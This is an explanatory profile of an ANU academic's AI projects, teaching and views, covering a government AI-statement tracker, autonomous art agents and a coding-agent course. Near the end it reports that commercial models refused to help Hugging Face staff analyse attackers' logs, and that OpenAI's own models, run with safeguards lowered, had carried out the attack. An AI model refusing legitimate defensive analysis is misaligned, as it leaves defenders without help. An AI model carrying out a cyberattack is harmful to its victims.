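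With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a bigram grid has 2.5 billion cells. A table covering the previous ten words would need about 10<sup>47</sup> rows, nearly all empty, because any collection of text contains only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations. LLM developers instead repeatedly adjust a network's weights to improve its predictions, and an adjustment made for one sentence also affects others. In the short text above, only a full stop follows "dog", so the bigram model can never produce "the dog sat". An LLM can produce it if it has learned from other sentences that dogs and cats do similar things.

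An LLM also uses attention, a mechanism that draws on relevant words from earlier in the text. After "The dog that chased the cats", a bigram model uses only "cats" and may well choose "were", but an LLM can use "dog" and choose "was". Companies then train their chatbots further to follow instructions, a step with no equivalent in the basic activity. Swift qualifies the slogan in his 2025 account, saying that the bigram model lacks long context, attention and scale, and he treats these gaps as openings for later lessons. The activity accurately shows how an LLM generates text one word at a time, but it gives a much less complete picture of how an LLM learns to predict.

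### Government AI statements and Slop Salon

Two of Swift's smaller projects deal with how governments describe their use of AI and what AI agents do when left to run. Since February 2025, Australian government agencies have had to publish AI transparency statements and update them at least once a year. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for AI transparency statements* requires the statements to cover how AI may affect the public and what safeguards are in place. But an agency can overwrite its old statement, so readers cannot see what has changed.

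On 11 November 2025, Swift was in the audience when Senator Katy Gallagher launched the public service's AI plan. He started archiving AI transparency statements on his laptop on the spot, according to the ANU School of Cybernetics' *About this tracker*. He announced the project the same day in *Tracking APS AI Transparency Statements* (2025). His program now saves every statement daily and records each change in Git, which programmers use to keep past versions of their code.

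By 12 June 2026 the tracker covered 126 agencies, of which 112 had published a statement, three had not and 11 were exempt. It had recorded 436 changes. It also measures how much of each statement's wording appears in neither the other statements nor the Digital Transformation Agency's template. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing scored 0%. A statement with a low score can still be accurate. The record lacks the first nine months of statements, and website redesigns can create false changes in it.

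The tracker is useful because it follows the statements over time. Swift (2025) says in *APS AI Tracker* that he built it because government paperwork is easiest to trust when someone keeps every draft. In February 2026 the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, reported that many agencies' statements were hard to find or uninformative. The tracker lets anyone check whether the wording has improved since.

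In May 2026, Swift and Jess Herrington, an artist and neuroscientist at the school, started Slop Salon, a group of six AI agents that make art and post it on the social network Bluesky. Swift wanted to know whether six agents with the same starting files would become different artists by reading one another's posts (Swift, 2026). All six have a file called SOUL.md, which Herrington drafted and the agents cannot edit. The file includes a request that they be honest about whether they are combining old ideas, exploring a style or changing its rules, but it doesn't set a subject.

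At launch, each agent ran once an hour on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent (an LLM that edits files and runs code in a loop to reach a goal). The agents now run about every half hour, using an open-weights Qwen model on a single graphics processor at ANU. Between sessions, they keep only what they have written in their files. According to the ANU School of Cybernetics' *Slop Salon*, nobody approves their posts in advance, and stopping them means turning off the timer that starts each session. Every account has a bot label, and anyone can read the agents' working files. Swift and Herrington call their own role stewardship, and Swift does not use the project to argue for a view on AI safety.

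After some months, the agents' profiles had diverged. One used the language of SOUL.md, while several referred to the mathematics of dynamical systems. The school attributes the differences to the agents' attention to one another, but other causes are possible. Each agent builds on its own notes, so small random differences can grow even without contact. The agents also began with different names, taken from Gertrude Stein, Vita Sackville-West and four other women who attended literary salons, and a language model may associate each name with a different style. Running another six agents that could not read one another's posts would help separate these explanations.

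## University teaching and his views on AI in it

By March 2026 Swift had designed about half a dozen university courses, according to *The road to COMP4020* (Swift 2026). In this series of blog posts, he planned the newest of them, a course on coding agents. He tries to make his courses as open as possible, for instance by putting lecture videos on a public website.

Much of his teaching before 2021 mixed code with art or music. In COMP1720, Art & Interaction in New Media, students learned to make art with code, and the 2019 course ended with an exhibition on the theme "listening in/listening out". COMP2300 was a more conventional course on how a computer's hardware runs programs. For 2020, Swift handed it to Charles Martin, his collaborator on touch-screen ensembles.

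In June 2018 Swift advertised for students to form a laptop orchestra. This became the ANU Laptop Ensemble, a course open to students from music, art, computer science and elsewhere. Each week the students played new pieces to one another, gave feedback and remixed what they had heard. The ensemble gave public concerts, and when COVID-19 closed venues in 2020 it streamed its final gig on YouTube. Martin later turned the course into Sound and Music Computing.

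Swift gave up COMP2300 to make time for a Reimagine Fellowship, which he won in August 2019 after proposing to bring art into ANU's engineering and computing degrees. The fellowship allowed him to start the code/creativity/culture studio, through which he planned to take art, music and code to high-school students. At one workshop, participants spun wheels labelled with the three words and then designed an assessment task for the studio. A related creative computing course for Year 11 students in Canberra was approved for 2021 through the ANU Extension programme.

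### From ChatGPT to coding agents

Swift was writing about AI tools before ChatGPT was released. In June 2022 he called GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, a force multiplier for programmers, but thought human expertise was still crucial. That October, in *AI in higher education* (Swift, 2022), he argued that universities had to consider how people would change their behaviour around such tools.

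Swift first tried ChatGPT on 7 December 2022 and published the conversation the same day in *A School of Cybernetics strategy meeting with ChatGPT* (Swift, 2022). He asked how cybernetics could help with practical problems, then asked again with Australia's 19th-century Overland Telegraph as the theme. The answers impressed him, although he thought they missed the breadth of the school's work. He also shared other people's fears about models that do not understand what they write, and concluded that society would have to get much better at "drinking from the bullshit firehose".

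His notes from that day, *Drinking from the bullshit firehose* (Swift, 2022), explain the worry. He meant "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense: talk by someone who does not care whether it is true. According to Brandolini's law, an internet adage, refuting bullshit takes about ten times as much effort as producing it, so Swift expected the volume of text to trouble educators more than its errors. He thought that detection software would only start an arms race, and that teachers should produce bullshit with their students and train them to recognise it.

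In *Are you ready for ChatGPT in the classroom this semester?* (Swift, 2023), from January 2023, he called the New York school system's ban on ChatGPT wrongheaded and hard to enforce. He advised teachers to ask why they set each essay and what it would mean if ChatGPT wrote it. He suggested having students put the essay question to ChatGPT and criticise the answer, perhaps against criteria they had written themselves. He also warned that OpenAI might start charging for ChatGPT, leaving some students unable to afford it.

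The following month he drafted rules for his own classes. *Academic integrity guidelines re* (Swift, 2023) allowed students to use ChatGPT in assessed work unless told otherwise, but required them to cite it. Students were responsible for every error in what they submitted and had to be able to explain it to a teacher. Markers would not use AI detectors. Swift was then the school's associate director for education, but he stressed that these were his personal views, not policy. The rules extended an existing practice. In 2021 he had published a form on which students declared borrowed code and collaborators with every assignment.

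The rule about citation is hard to enforce without detectors. A student could have ChatGPT write an essay, read it carefully, not cite ChatGPT, and still be able to explain the essay when asked. Questioning every student would catch more of those who had not understood their work, but it takes a lot of staff time, which Swift expected easily generated text to exhaust. He also left open whether markers should give less credit for work done with ChatGPT than for equally good work done without it.

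By February 2025 some universities were signing large contracts with AI companies. California State University, for example, had arranged for OpenAI to provide ChatGPT to 500,000 students and academics. Swift argued against such exclusive deals in *DeepSeek and shallow moats* (Swift, 2025), an article for Times Higher Education. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released R1, a model that rivalled OpenAI's on many tests and that anyone with suitable hardware could download and run. Swift's concern was that if a newcomer could catch up so quickly, a university that committed to one supplier might soon have an inferior product. He also objected that the contract would take money from salaries and tutoring.

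Swift compared such deals to the early 2010s, when universities rushed to build massive open online course platforms and later abandoned most of them. The comparison is loose, because those universities paid to build their own platforms, whereas a university that subscribes to ChatGPT can leave when its contract ends. It is more useful as a warning about fashions in technology than as an argument about suppliers.

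His posts on coding agents are more enthusiastic. In July 2025 he wrote that the real change was removing the human bottleneck, since an agent can act without asking first. That December he wrote that agents made code feel plastic because they took over much of the mental effort of large rewrites. In *COMP4020/8020* (Swift, 2025), he still placed himself with neither the "boosters" nor the "doomers" of AI. By May 2026, in *On Agentic Tools and Lock-in* (Swift, 2026), he thought LLMs might be the first technology of his career to live up to the hype. He also grieved for the feeling of mastery he used to get from writing code, which he realised had been part of his identity at work.

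Over these years Swift went from helping teachers cope with AI to building a course around it. He continued to think that students must take responsibility for their work and explain it, that they need practice judging what a model produces, and that they should all have access to the tools.

### Agentic Coding Studio

The School of Computing asked Swift to create a new course for 2026, although he had left for Cybernetics in 2021. He proposed Rapid Prototyping for the Web in about September 2025. In March 2026 he renamed it Agentic Coding Studio, because many of its ideas applied beyond the web. It first ran from 27 July to 30 October 2026, as COMP4020 for undergraduates and COMP8020 for postgraduates, according to ANU's class summary. Swift was the convenor, and one of the three tutors was Ushini Attanayake, who had led the 2020 study of an agent that disrupts livecoders.

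The course trains judgement. Swift writes in *COMP4020* (Swift, March 2026) that once code is easy to produce, "knowing whether it's worth producing is the whole game". The course uses the studio crit, which he borrowed from art schools and had already used in the Laptop Ensemble. Each student receives a brief, builds a working prototype with a coding agent, and shows it to about 20 classmates and a tutor, who discuss the prototype and how the student made it.

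In week 5, for example, the brief was to make a musical instrument. A coding agent can write a synthesiser and check that the program runs, but it cannot hear the result, so the student has to listen and decide what to change. The next week's brief was to make a small game. According to ANU's course website, tests and human judgement have "different jobs" in this task. A test can check that the score adds up, but someone has to play the game to find out whether it is fun.

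The weekly lectures taught ways to control an agent. One covered "backpressure", meaning automatic checks that quickly reject bad work. Others covered what to put in the agent's working memory and how to verify that it had finished a task. The verification lecture also introduced "cognitive debt", which occurs when a program's owner no longer understands it. Tests cannot detect this because the program may still pass them all.

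In the first half of the semester, students built static sites, which run entirely in the visitor's browser. They then moved on to full-stack applications, which also have a server and a database. The marks were divided as follows:

| Task | Weight | Work required |
|---|---|---|
| Ten studio crits | 20% | For each crit, one mark for the prototype and one for the discussion |
| Assignment 1 | 20% | An interactive explainer |
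| Assignment 2 | 20% | A website for a university course of the student's own design |
| Final project | 40% | A full-stack web application, with a reflection on how the student worked |

Swift wanted to assess process as well as product in *COMP4020* (Swift, April 2026). He explained that if a student can get a good website by pasting the brief into Claude once, the marker can't tell from the website when the student let the agent run, stepped in or started again. The criteria for the first two assignments therefore include how the student "directed, grounded and corrected the agent". In each crit, the mark for discussion covers the student's account of how the agent did the work.

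Marking students on their process is difficult because they can tidy up the story afterwards or have an LLM write it. Swift saw this in April and planned to collect complete logs of every session with the agent, so that markers could check students' claims against them. The class summary requires only "evidence of process", without specifying logs. Tutors can also check claims by questioning students in live crits, but the crits carry only a fifth of the marks.

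### How the course differed from the plan

Swift changed several other parts of the design between his blog posts and the first semester:

| Part of the course | Plan on the blog | Course that ran |
|---|---|---|
| Assignments | A static site, a database app and a real-time app | Two static sites and a full-stack application |
| Material to hand in | Code, full logs, a product video and a behind-the-scenes video | A working site or app, its code, evidence of process and a short written account |
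| Weekly work | A new prototype for each of ten crits | No new weekly prototype for at least three crits |
| Where students worked | A fresh, isolated cloud machine each week | Apparently their own laptops, with finished work on GitHub Pages or Fly.io |

The weekly written reflection went through three versions. In March Swift planned three questions: "why this?", "what made it better?" and "any good?" The second was about feedback, which might come from a failed test, trying out the prototype or a confused friend. Students would answer each question in at most 280 characters, because he thought that anyone who needed more had probably not found the point yet. In April, after talking to Lorenn Ruster about her work on responsibility pledges, Swift replaced two of the questions with pledges specific enough that a student could fail to keep them. When the course ran, students wrote about the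 developer they wanted to become and the breakthrough that had moved their work forward.

In April, Swift did not know how to assess whether students understood how a coding agent worked, and not just how to use one. Students must now explain the agent's abilities, its use of tools and the information it had in their crits, which assesses that understanding.

The isolated machines were a safety measure. Swift wanted students to let agents work without asking permission for each step, on computers that held nothing personal and were easy to wipe. An agent doing this on a student's own laptop could delete or expose private files. It is unclear from the class summary whether students ran agents without approval prompts.

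Two of Swift's more unusual ideas are also missing from the class summary. One was to enrol an AI agent to build prototypes alongside the students, though he worried this might produce a "dead classroom". The other, which he proposed in April, was a separate studio group for ANU academics who wanted to take the course without credit.

Swift had also hoped to learn about coding agents from the class. In a survey of current methods, he found many theories and little proof. The computer scientist John Regehr, for example, recommends constraining an agent so tightly that only one output is correct, while the programmer Harper Reed starts by writing a detailed specification. Swift called the course an experiment in which 100 to 200 students would try such methods and report back. Their reports could show which methods are workable, but not whether one is better than another, because students chose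 their own methods and projects and, as with Viscotheque, there was no control group.

He promised to publish what the class found. The final projects were due on 9 November 2026, and no results or enrolment figures appear to be public yet. Before enrolment closed, he estimated that up to 200 students would take the course. Brown University in the United States ran a similar course, Agentic Studio, in spring 2026 for students with only some programming experience. Its teachers set it up as a research project and have published an overview in Brown's *For Visitors*.

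### Anthropic's credits and the question of lock-in

Giving so many students a leading coding agent is expensive. Swift wanted Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, to sponsor the access, and his fallback was to run downloadable models on the university's own machines. On 2 April 2026 he announced that he and Alex Potanin of the School of Computing had received $500,000 in Claude credits for students in COMP4020. He called it a "no-strings-attached gift".

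ANU's announcement describes a wider purpose for the donation, which it values at A$500,000. It quotes Potanin, who was leading the introduction of generative AI for the school's students. He listed Swift's course among several that would use the credits, along with the large first-year course COMP1730 and COMP4130, with more to follow over the next couple of years. Both accounts give the same sum and involve Potanin, so they almost certainly refer to one gift. Swift was writing for people following his course, and ANU's version is the better guide to how the school is sharing the credits, though neither account gives COMP4020's share.

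Potanin said the donation would give every student access regardless of their finances, which addresses the problem Swift had raised in January 2023. COMP4020 students received an allowance of credits, so they did not have to pay for Claude themselves.

In 2025 Swift argued against exclusive contracts that take money from teaching. The gift does not contradict this outright, since neither account of it mentions exclusivity. But students in COMP4020 had to be able to run Claude Code, and the credits work only with Claude. A university can come to depend on a supplier without a contract if the product is free and all the teaching materials are written for it.

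Swift addressed this kind of worry in May, in a response to Lars Faye's post *Agentic Coding is a Trap*. He wrote that he had been more locked in to Emacs, his former text editor, than he was to Claude. His instructions to the agent are plain text files, and moving them to a competing product generally means renaming a file from CLAUDE.md to AGENTS.md. He reckoned he would be just as productive with another supplier within about an hour.

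This is convincing for an experienced programmer working alone, but a course is harder to move to another supplier. Staff would have to replace the free credits, set up new accounts and rewrite instructions for the whole class. Students may also keep using the tool they learned on, which gives an AI company a commercial reason to donate. But most of what COMP4020 teaches would still apply with another supplier, since specifications, testing and code review do not depend on Claude, and the marking criteria do not name it.

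Swift returned to the subject in August, two weeks into the semester, in *The moats are still shallow but the stakes are much higher* (Swift, 2026). He repeated his advice to avoid depending on one provider and extended it to teaching, warning that courses and assessment built around one company's products would soon be out of date. He estimated that the best closed models had stayed only three to six months ahead of open ones. He did not mention Anthropic's credits or his own course's use of Claude Code. Readers would have benefited from knowing about both, although he was hardly arguing in his sponsor's favour.

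In the article, he also criticised how AI companies try to prevent misuse. After attackers broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, its staff asked commercial models to analyse the attackers' logs. The models' safeguards blocked the requests, so the staff completed the analysis with a Chinese model on their own machines. OpenAI later acknowledged that its own models had carried out the attack while running with some of their safeguards turned down for a test. Swift concluded that restricting access keeps people safe only while the companies restricting it have a monopoly on capable models. He recommended that universities have their own model ready before they need one.

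The incident supports that recommendation, but his other evidence supports the broader claim less well. An assessment by the British and American governments found that Kimi K3, a leading open model, would attempt cyberattacks but was much worse at them than the best American models. Restricting the strongest models may still gain time, even if other companies eventually catch up.

### Students who refuse AI

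In an April post about "conscientious objectors", Swift considered what he would say to a student who was firmly against AI but curious about COMP4020. He did not list the student's reasons, since he thought it too easy to win arguments against imaginary opponents. His other posts suggest two. In a note in his 2023 guidelines, he acknowledged that AI companies had appropriated the skilled work of the millions of people whose writing and images trained their models. Faye's post raised the question of whether programmers who hand the hard parts to an agent ever learn to do them.

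Swift replied with a line attributed to the artist Nam June Paik, "I use technology in order to hate it properly". He suggested that the student take the course, give the best tools a serious try and then decide, because even a student who never wanted to touch them again would have made an informed choice. He said that the course was optional and that he would not force anyone to use an agent. Students could write all their prototypes by hand, although he expected this to take much more time and effort.

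The invitation suits students who doubt that the tools are any good, but it does little for those who think using them is wrong, because that objection doesn't depend on how well the tools work. A student who objects to how companies obtained their training data would learn nothing relevant from a semester of using Claude, and would have to do what they object to.

The offer to let students code by hand also fits poorly with how the course ran. The class summary lists Claude Code as required, and students earn marks in both assignments and crits for how they worked with the agent. In the final project, they have to justify their "agent workflow". Tutors may have made exceptions, but under the published criteria a student who coded by hand would struggle to earn those marks, however good their software was.

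Swift's point that COMP4020 is optional is stronger, but it applies only to his own course. He acknowledged that teachers of introductory computer science do not have this advantage. Anthropic's credits are also going to a large first-year course.

Swift was less certain about the loss of skill. His gut feeling was that the struggle of writing code is "somewhat necessary", just as children still learn arithmetic although calculators are everywhere, but he did not think anyone had a precise answer. COMP4020 cannot provide one, because its students are final-year undergraduates or postgraduates, and most probably learned to program before coding agents could do it for them.
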